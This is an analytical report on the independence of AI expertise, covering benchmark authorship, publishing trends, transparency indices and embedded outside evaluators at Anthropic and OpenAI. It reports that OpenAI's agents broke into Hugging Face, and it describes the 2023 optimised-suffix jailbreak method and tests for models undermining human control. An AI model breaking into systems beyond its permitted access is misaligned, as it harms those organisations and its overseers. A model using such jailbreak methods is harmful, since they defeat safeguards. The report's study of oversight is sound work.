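| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 5% | Surge AI | OpenAI model |

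Companies working without universities or nonprofits wrote tests worth 55% of the score. Stanford researchers and their partners developed tests worth 25%. Another 10% comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, working with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Academics who could never train a leading model can still write a test for one, because writing a test mainly takes expertise and time.

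A company can also supply the tasks used to test its own models. In June 2026, GDPval-AA had the most weight in the index, at 20%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and its tasks came from OpenAI. This didn't obviously help OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 scored 1,531 on it while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818. Artificial Analysis dropped the test in October. By then it had also dropped SciCode and GPQA, two tests written mostly by university researchers that together counted for 14% in June, and it added Terminal-Bench-Science in October at 15%. University researchers seem to be keeping their place as test writers, although they have to keep producing new tests to do so.

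AI models now do much of the marking. Tests worth 60% of the score use at least one model from a company in the ranking as a judge, including tests worth 45% for which an OpenAI model is the only AI judge. On factual questions, the judge mostly compares an answer with the correct one, which leaves little room for favouritism. Judging a long report involves more discretion, so Artificial Analysis divides that work among models from three companies. The October results show no obvious sign of bias, since OpenAI's models led none of the four tests for which an OpenAI model was the only AI judge.

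Running the tests can cost more than academics can easily afford. Claude Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion tokens of input on the index and produced 275 million tokens of output. The output alone would cost $11,000 at the list price. Even with the largest available discount on all the input, a single evaluation would cost more than $15,000 in total. A university group could pay for this occasionally, but would struggle to do so for every new release.

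Keeping questions private makes a test harder to cheat on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for mistakes, which benchmarks do contain. Researchers at Stanford University developed a statistical method that flags possibly invalid questions for experts to review. Stanford HAI reports the results as error rates of up to 42%, for a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, but this appears to be a misreading. The chart's axis measures precision among the 50 most suspicious questions, and the text gives the method's best precision as 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The figure is probably the number of questions the experts rejected, and is weak evidence about the rest of the test.

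Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis Stanford HAI summarises, argue that companies can test several private variants of a model on Arena before choosing one to publish. Some of the difference between variants is luck, so picking the best of many inflates the score. Companies with more data from Arena's users can also train their models to suit those users' tastes. Arena began as a project by Berkeley researchers and is now a company.

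For public warnings, tests of harm matter more than rankings of ability, and outsiders seem to test for harm better than developers do. A 2025 study cited by Stanford HAI found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was often sparse and declining, while outside researchers examined harmful content and unequal performance more rigorously. But much of the work on benchmarks measures ability, and a good score on a general ranking reveals very little about these problems.

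### Models and methods from outside the companies

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, is the clearest exception to the companies' dominance. It publishes the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, performed about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger.

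Stanford HAI attributes the smaller model's comparable scores entirely to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. This is encouraging for organisations with small budgets, but a few similar scores don't show that the two models are equally capable, especially if the larger one was already scoring near the maximum. Harder tests separate models more clearly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best model scored 63% in October 2026, while most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored less than 10%.

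Ai2 may contribute more to independent expertise than its one notable model of 2025 suggests. Its staff have built large models from start to finish, so they know about the failures and compromises that rarely appear in company announcements. Outsiders can also repeat parts of Ai2's work, which they can't do with a model available only through a company's website.

In China, some university groups have stayed close to the leading developers, partly by becoming companies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua. In May 2023, ChatGLM-6B, which the company had developed with the university, was the top Chinese model on Arena. By March 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5 was the top open-weight model from any country.

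Epoch counts Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua University, as industry. A successful university group can therefore raise the industry share by starting a company, even if the same people do the same work. The industry label is still the right one for judging whether their warnings would be independent, because their income now depends on the models they build. Tsinghua itself still produces notable models, and produced as many in 2025 as DeepSeek did.

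Counts of models also leave out methods that companies take from universities. In 2022, a team mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, which speeds up transformers by reducing the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory. Companies now use it widely to train and run large models. A year later, other Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Meta used it to train Llama 3.1, which is counted as a notable model from Meta.

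Universities can contribute a great deal to the leading models without building any. Their researchers may understand an important component better than most company employees do, and they didn't need a company job to learn about it. But they can't work out from one component how the finished model behaves, and a company that doesn't publish its methods may never tell them that it uses their work.

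## Who publishes AI research, and on which subjects

Universities build almost none of the leading models, but they still write most AI papers. Their share depends on which papers researchers count and how they classify papers written jointly by universities and companies. At the leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, according to a 2023 *Science* article by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications of every kind in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits, excluding those whose authors' employers are unknown.

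Part of the gap comes from where companies choose to publish. Conference papers made up only 23.8% of the 2024 total, but a company that wants to recruit AI specialists, or to have them adopt its methods, gains more from a paper at NeurIPS than from one in a little-read journal. Companies' share of papers also varies by country. They wrote about a quarter of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones, so given the worldwide figure, their share elsewhere must be much lower.

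### One mixed paper, four answers

Suppose three university researchers and one company researcher write a paper together. Whole counting gives each sector one full credit, so the paper counts twice. Fractional counting gives academia three-quarters of a credit and industry one-quarter. "Any author" counting, which the *Science* article used, treats it as an industry paper. Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited papers credits such a paper to neither sector.

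The choice greatly affects the totals. The table shows industry's share of ten imaginary papers: six by universities alone, one by a company alone and three like the paper above.

| Method | Industry's credit for each mixed paper | Industry's total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any author | 1 | 4 of 10 papers | 40% |
| Whole counting | 1 (and 1 for academia) | 4 of 13 credits | 31% |
| Fractional counting | 0.25 | 1.75 of 10 credits | 18% |
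| Companies alone | 0 | 1 of 10 papers | 10% |

Real papers show the same effect. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos studied AI papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them formally. When every organisation involved in a paper received one credit, companies received around 10% of the credits. But the 15 most active companies alone had authors on about 25% of the papers between 2015 and 2019.

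The share of papers with no company author is probably the most useful figure for independent warnings, because a company may insist on approving a joint paper before publication. That share still includes company-funded university papers, like those Gnewuch and Ruas counted.

### Preprints since ChatGPT

The most recent large count is by Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected about 127,000 papers from arXiv's artificial intelligence category, posted between 2021 and 2025, and looked up the authors' employers. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the papers by sector, relying on email addresses where the employer's name was unclear. They checked 100 papers by hand and found that the model had sorted 93 correctly. They instructed the model to count government laboratories as academic.

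The percentages below are calculated from their counts. The three sector columns leave out papers that the model could not classify.

| Year | Papers | Academia only | Companies only | Both | Unclassified, as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 62% | 9% | 30% | 32% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 61% | 8% | 31% | 30% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 63% | 8% | 30% | 28% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 64% | 8% | 27% | 29% |
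| 2025 | 44,832 | 65% | 9% | 26% | 37% |

The number of papers tripled in the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, but the split between sectors barely changed. Companies had an author on 39% of the classified papers in 2022 and 35% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal call the surge a "ChatGPT effect", but their evidence is mostly the timing, and they had no comparison group.

The unclassified papers are a bigger problem. To estimate who wrote them, the researchers checked 50 from each year by hand and assumed the rest were split the same way. With this correction, the share of papers with a company author was 36% in both 2021 and 2025, so the small decline in the table may not be real.

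The correction also produced one misleading result, a 105% rise in company-only papers between 2023 and 2024. Much of that rise comes from just four extra papers in the sample, which contained three company-only papers for 2023 and seven for 2024. In the uncorrected counts, company-only papers rose by 56%, about as fast as academic ones.

The study also tested whether the two sectors work together less than chance would predict. If a share *p* of all authors work for companies, and a paper has *k* authors chosen at random, then:

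chance of a mixed paper = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* − *p*^*k*

The published counts imply that *p* is about 28%. A five-author paper would then have an 80% chance of including both sectors, but only about 20% of papers do. Dividing 20% by 80% gives an index of 0.25. The monthly figures mostly fell between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after the correction for unclassified papers.

Maganur and Kejriwal see this as a sign of a deep divide between the sectors, perhaps because academics lack computing power. The comparison is too demanding to show that. People mostly write papers with colleagues who work nearby, so researchers at any two groups of universities would probably score well below one too. A more useful finding is that the index showed no sustained rise over five years. Companies' enormous investment in AI since 2022 does not seem to have led academics to write more of their papers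 with company staff.

### Citations and borrowed methods

Companies have more influence than their share of papers suggests. In Klinger and colleagues' arXiv data, which end in August 2020, papers with a company author averaged 26.5 citations, and other papers averaged 13.6. The median was only one citation for papers with a company author and zero for the rest. A company author was still associated with about twice as many citations after adjusting for the year, the subject and the number of institutions.

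*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) reports that 17 large technology companies had authors on 38% of the papers with company involvement and received 57% of the citations, or about twice as many citations per paper as other companies. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), company papers averaged 24.3 citations even without the three most productive companies, compared with 17.2 for university papers.

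Citations measure attention as well as quality, since a paper from Google may attract readers because of the company's name. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) therefore also looks at which methods developers adopted. This Epoch AI comparison covers 66,175 papers by leading companies from 2010 to mid-2023. It lists the innovations behind large language models, traces each to the earliest paper describing it, and checks which of the ten largest publicly documented models used it.

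Developers had adopted Google's innovations far more often than any other company's, even with DeepMind's counted separately. OpenAI's came second, adopted about a third as often, followed by Meta's and DeepMind's. Google and Microsoft had the most papers and citations. Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers but received far fewer citations per author. Cottier and colleagues had to add 82 OpenAI papers by hand because OpenAlex listed so few, and they found Anthropic too new to assess by its publications.

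Innovations, like mixed papers, can be hard to credit to either a company or a university. Layer normalisation, one of the main examples credited to Google, keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a manageable range during training. It came from three researchers at the University of Toronto, one of whom, Geoffrey Hinton, also worked for Google. The comparison is good evidence that a few companies' research shaped modern language models, but weaker evidence that universities contributed little.

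### Leading less or publishing less

Companies' share of the most-cited papers has recently fallen. In Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the top 100, companies alone produced 17 papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Companies are still well represented through joint work. Google had authors on seven of the 2024 papers, Microsoft and Tencent on five each, Amazon on four and Baidu on three.

More joint work can't explain the whole decline, however. Google's figure includes every paper with a Google author, and it still fell from 20 in 2022 to ten in 2023 and seven in 2024. The 2024 list may change as citations build up, but Google would need 13 more papers on it to get back to 20.

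The simplest explanation for companies' falling share of papers is that everyone else is writing more. Klinger and colleagues found that the leading companies' share of arXiv papers was already falling in 2019 because their output held steady while the total grew quickly. More recently, company-only preprints in Maganur and Kejriwal's data rose from 822 in 2022 to 2,594 in 2025, so companies as a group have not stopped publishing.

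The companies that build the most advanced models may be publishing less. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tracked papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from five companies and six American universities. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a report by the journalists Heikkilä and Morris that DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. They also note that DeepMind has moved from pure research towards developing Gemini, Google's main AI product, so its staff may have less time to write papers.

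Their count by itself is weak evidence for a policy of secrecy, because it also shows declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington in a year when the number of AI preprints grew by half. Missing data probably explain some of the fall, since the researchers relied on OpenAlex for most institutions. OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites. Studies that use only OpenAlex therefore miss much of what two leading developers publish.

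Commercial competition is a good reason to expect more secrecy. Klinger and colleagues suggest that technology giants could publish freely because publishing helped them recruit, rivals lacked the data and computers to exploit the results fully, and the companies mostly operated in neighbouring markets. Several of them now sell directly competing AI models, so a useful method in a published paper could help a rival within months.

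Companies built nearly all the notable models of 2025, which makes it harder to believe that their influence is falling. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code. The best explanation of the evidence is that a few leading companies are keeping more of their valuable work private while other companies continue to publish. If so, outsiders who judge industry's position by its papers will underestimate how far ahead it is.

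### Whether company research is narrower

Klinger and colleagues also tested whether companies have narrowed the range of AI research. They worried that a field committed to one method might be slow to change if that method proved to have serious faults. Deep learning itself depended on backpropagation, a training technique that a few researchers kept working on for decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful.

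A computer program first sorted the words in the papers' abstracts into 750 topics. The researchers discarded 193 that were too common to be informative, along with some they could not interpret. They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly papers are spread across topics. The Weitzman measure looks at how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many papers each one has. The third, the Rao–Stirling index, combines both ideas:

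diversity = sum of (*pᵢ* × *pⱼ* × *dᵢⱼ*) over all pairs of different topics

Here *pᵢ* and *pⱼ* are two topics' shares of the research, and *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the topics, which is smaller when they often appear in the same papers. If research is split equally between two completely unrelated topics (a distance of 1), the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, because the pair is counted in both orders. If one topic grows to 90% of the research, the index falls to 0.18. It also falls if the topics stay equal in size but become more closely related.

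The balance and Rao–Stirling measures show that diversity rose quickly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to new problems, and levelled off from 2017. The "narrowing" in the title is therefore mostly a levelling-off, with hints of a decline. Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest by all three measures in repeated samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, allowing for the number of papers each had published. Most of their 18 estimates of the effect of being a company pointed towards narrower research, but only five were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, judging by the test statistics. The paper's table marks all 18 as significant at the 10% level, which must be a mistake, because some are almost indistinguishable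 from zero.

Four leading universities, MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford, were also among the institutions that studied the narrowest range of topics, along with Google and Microsoft. Smaller universities in other countries tended to study a wider range. The four were among the universities that worked most with companies, which could have influenced their choice of topics, but it is just as possible that ambitious researchers everywhere were pursuing the method that worked best.

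Companies concentrated on recommendation systems, online advertising, software for graphics chips and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Academics were more likely to study medical scans, healthcare, epidemics and the legal and ethical effects of AI. However, companies were over-represented in one area that matters for safety, the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. Such inputs are a practical problem for companies with products to protect.

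Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be wasteful, for example if academics keep using old methods because they lack the equipment for new ones. Deep learning has also achieved far more since 2020 than its critics expected, so concentrating on it looks better now than it did then. But the worry about safety remains, because if nearly all advanced systems work in a similar way, researchers who understand a different approach may be hard to find when the common one fails.

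A newer study, *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025), examines how the sectors influence each other by comparing papers and their published software in four areas of AI, including language processing and an older method called expert systems. Most papers still had only academic authors, and these differed clearly from papers with company authors. Mixed teams chose questions and working practices closer to industry's, and both their papers and their software were more successful. This supports the idea that companies influence academics mainly through joint work, though the academics who joined those teams may already have shared industry's interests.

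### What influential papers value

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 to see what the researchers considered worth achieving. Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), lists 67 values that the papers promoted. The most common was performance, followed by building on past work, generalisation (working well on new data) and efficiency.

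*Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021), a summary of an early version of the study, says that the share of the most-cited papers with a company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 71% in 2018–19. The share with an author from a large technology company rose from 11% to 58%. Birhane cites Ahmed and Wahed's finding that 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers had company authors in 2019. Company authors were therefore about twice as common among the most-cited papers as among all papers at those conferences.

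These results don't show that companies gave the field its values. Academics also like methods that perform well, and the figures don't show whether company papers promoted performance more than university papers did. The results also come from a high point for companies. The fall in Google's presence among Stanford HAI's top 100 suggests that the trend has since reversed, although that list covers every kind of publication and isn't directly comparable to the study.

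### Which risks each sector studies

The best recent evidence on safety research comes from Strauss and colleagues, who work on a project about disclosure by AI companies. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, using a keyword search followed by a check by a language model.

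With fractional counting, the universities wrote 438 of the safety papers and the companies wrote 255. Safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so companies do not neglect the subject as a whole. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two different totals for each sector's output.

Companies lead more clearly in citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities. Such totals can depend heavily on a single paper. The data exclude about 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper, on training language models to follow instructions. Without them, OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709.

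Companies and universities study different problems. Most company safety research was on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and on testing models' abilities and flaws. Much of this work examined models before the public used them. University researchers did more work on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently by race or income. Companies published little on policy or on what happens after a model is released.

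Strauss and colleagues then searched all the papers, not just those on safety, for words related to particular risks or sensitive uses. The table gives their fractional counts and rates calculated from each sector's output.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
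| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities paid more attention to medicine and misinformation, while companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. This makes commercial sense, because customers notice when a product invents facts, whereas misinformation mostly harms people who didn't buy the product. The rates were similar on most other subjects. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these areas, but the areas made up about 4% of company papers and only 6% of university papers, so the criticism applies to both.

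The keyword search identified medical papers by words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed many others. It also included papers that were not about risk, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research. The data end in March 2025, too early to include much research on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

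Commercial incentives explain only part of the pattern. Many safety researchers, in universities as well as companies, are most worried about future systems escaping human control, so they study the model itself. Strauss and colleagues treat this as a distraction from present harms. Their criticism looks weaker now that companies' AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers, but more ordinary harms may still go unstudied.

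The clearest gap is in research on how chatbots affect their users. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on emotional relationships with chatbots, although families had already sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over alleged harm to teenagers. The companies have the conversation records that would show how common such problems are, but publishing an analysis could help the people suing them. University researchers have less reason to avoid publishing, but they rarely have access to the records.

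## What outside experts can inspect

Outside researchers usually study a company's model as a customer would, by sending it questions and reading the answers. Some companies let anyone download a model's weights, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected evaluators work inside their companies. Each kind of access lets outsiders check different claims about danger.

| Access | What an outsider can check | What an outsider can't check |
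|---|---|---|
| Public chat or programming interface | Whether a model can give dangerous help, invents facts or treats some users worse | Whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it |
| Open weights | How easily someone could remove the safeguards, and what happens inside the model as it answers | Which part of the training caused a fault |
| Training data and code | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions | Whether staff ignored a warning sign |
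| Internal records | Whether staff followed the company's safety rules, and what models did in internal use | Anything that nobody recorded |
| Unreleased models | Whether a model is dangerous before customers get it | What the next model will do |

### Testing from the outside

A programming interface, or API, lets a researcher's software send a model thousands of questions. This is a good way to find dangerous behaviour, since one set of working instructions for a weapon shows that the model can produce them. It can't reliably rule such behaviour out, because even after a thousand refusals another wording might still succeed. The company can also change the model behind the interface, and then nobody can repeat the test.

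Open weights solve some of these problems. Researchers with the hardware can keep an exact copy of the model, examine its internal calculations and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive.

University research on open weights has also exposed faults in closed models. In 2023, Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, looked for strings of apparently meaningless text that would make a model comply with a harmful request. They used the weights of Vicuna, an open-weight model, to calculate which changes to a string made Vicuna more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help. They kept the best change and repeated this many times. The resulting strings often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard too, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude. The team did not have the weights of any of these products, and would have had little chance of finding the strings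 by guessing.

With access to training data and code, outside experts could investigate why a model behaves as it does. They could also check whether it did well on a safety test because its developer had trained it on similar questions. This is mostly impossible now, even for models with open weights.

Some dangers appear only inside the company. Evaluators used to do most of their testing on the finished model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A model could also do harm while only company staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Other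 risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

Nobody can use a public interface to check how a company responded to a warning raised inside it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in this argument because it now works inside OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

### What companies disclose

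The most common type of release among the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's data was access through an API without the option to download, which applied to 45 models. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code and made the code open source for four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source code as had unreleased code.

Companies also disclose less about the size of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their most resource-intensive recent models. The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably more because companies stopped reporting them than because models stopped growing.

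The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project run mainly by university researchers. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and the rest cover the model itself and its use after release. The team asked 23 companies to report on their practices. It had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies it scored, including Anthropic and xAI. AI agents helped with the search, and team members checked each item by hand.

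The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the first edition's average of 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were in the middle, averaging 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

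The fall in the average score exaggerates the change in company behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) included four companies for the first time, all with low scores. The group averages suggest that the overall average would have been about 49 without them, so their inclusion accounts for roughly half the fall. The 2025 edition also raised the standard for several indicators.

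Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, though the stricter indicators may explain part of these drops.

A high score means that a company discloses a lot, not necessarily that it is safe. The score also partly reflects effort, because companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. The scores are most useful for showing what outsiders don't know about the companies whose models matter most.

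Companies may be disclosing more to selected people and less to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. This could improve oversight if the recipients are competent and free to object, but everyone else must rely on their judgement.

### The outside evaluators

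METR, the nonprofit that assessed how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up, lists at least 25 technical staff. It gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. It does use large amounts of free model access from those companies. In late 2025, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the following year. Anthropic, at its most recent rate, spends $5 million on computing and infrastructure in little more than an hour.

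Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. It is also one of METR's funders. The government funds the institute, but it has had no legal right to test companies' unreleased models and has done so by agreement with them. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also worked mainly through agreements.

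University groups need no permission to study open weights or public disclosures. The eight-person Transparency Index team, with members at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, took a year to produce the 2025 edition. Kevin Klyman, one of its leaders, started a job that October at Google, one of the companies the index scores. The team had already finalised the scores, Klyman took no further part, and a colleague reviewed his contributions. Those precautions were sensible, but the project still lost an experienced critic.

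Outside experts have needed a company's invitation to examine its unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, which customers often see only in summary. Four competing companies cooperated with one small nonprofit, so this kind of access is clearly practical, though the companies were free to refuse it.

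### METR at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026), the company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

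These terms are better than the previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report on the dangers of its models. For that review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything. It redacted nothing, but the three METR researchers had worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

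METR had much deeper access for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also redacted far more of this assessment. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom, because a company has more to remove when the evaluator has seen more secrets.

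The access still gave the public information it could not have learned otherwise. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

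In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to take more precautions. Someone with only the public report could have suspected that the models had crossed the threshold, but would have had no figures to support the suspicion.

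METR also published its own estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each gets the access that OpenAI agrees it needs for its work, which can include source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and discussions with staff. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

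The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine human control | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to the agreed project | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
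| Main limits on publication | Redactions in set categories | Redactions; staff statements need confirmation | Redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake, but it could also suppress a true account that only one person can give. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can disclose that the company refused to confirm something.

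*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

Transluce will be able to test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but the agreement doesn't let it publish any results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because an unreleased model may be the one the public most needs to hear about. If Transluce found that such a model was dangerous, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Kolter, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers behind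 the 2023 attack on chatbots, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of that committee. He has real expertise, but as a director he is no longer an outsider.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The findings from its project with OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The project could be very useful for safety, but Goodfire is a less convincing judge of OpenAI if OpenAI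 might buy it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices. He also argues that OpenAI has not kept the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits on its project might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

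### Whether an invited assessor is independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to the industry, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. SE Gyges argues that under financial auditing standards, METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

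Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work but is misleading about power, because a bank can't dismiss examiners whose conclusions it dislikes.

The case in favour rests on METR's funding and record. Its staff don't need Anthropic's approval to get paid, and they have published conclusions the company would probably have preferred to avoid. Under the new terms, METR can also tell readers when redactions have weakened a report. If Anthropic stopped working with METR after a critical finding, journalists would notice, and the break would itself be a kind of warning. METR also works with several developers, so it could survive the loss of one.

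Both sides have a point, because METR doesn't depend on AI companies for income but does depend on them for access, so it meets only half of this report's definition of an independent expert. It is still far better placed to give a credible warning than an employee who owns shares in the company or a professor who has never seen the system. Open confrontation is probably less of a danger than evaluators gradually learning which requests companies approve, much as academics learn which proposals win company grants.

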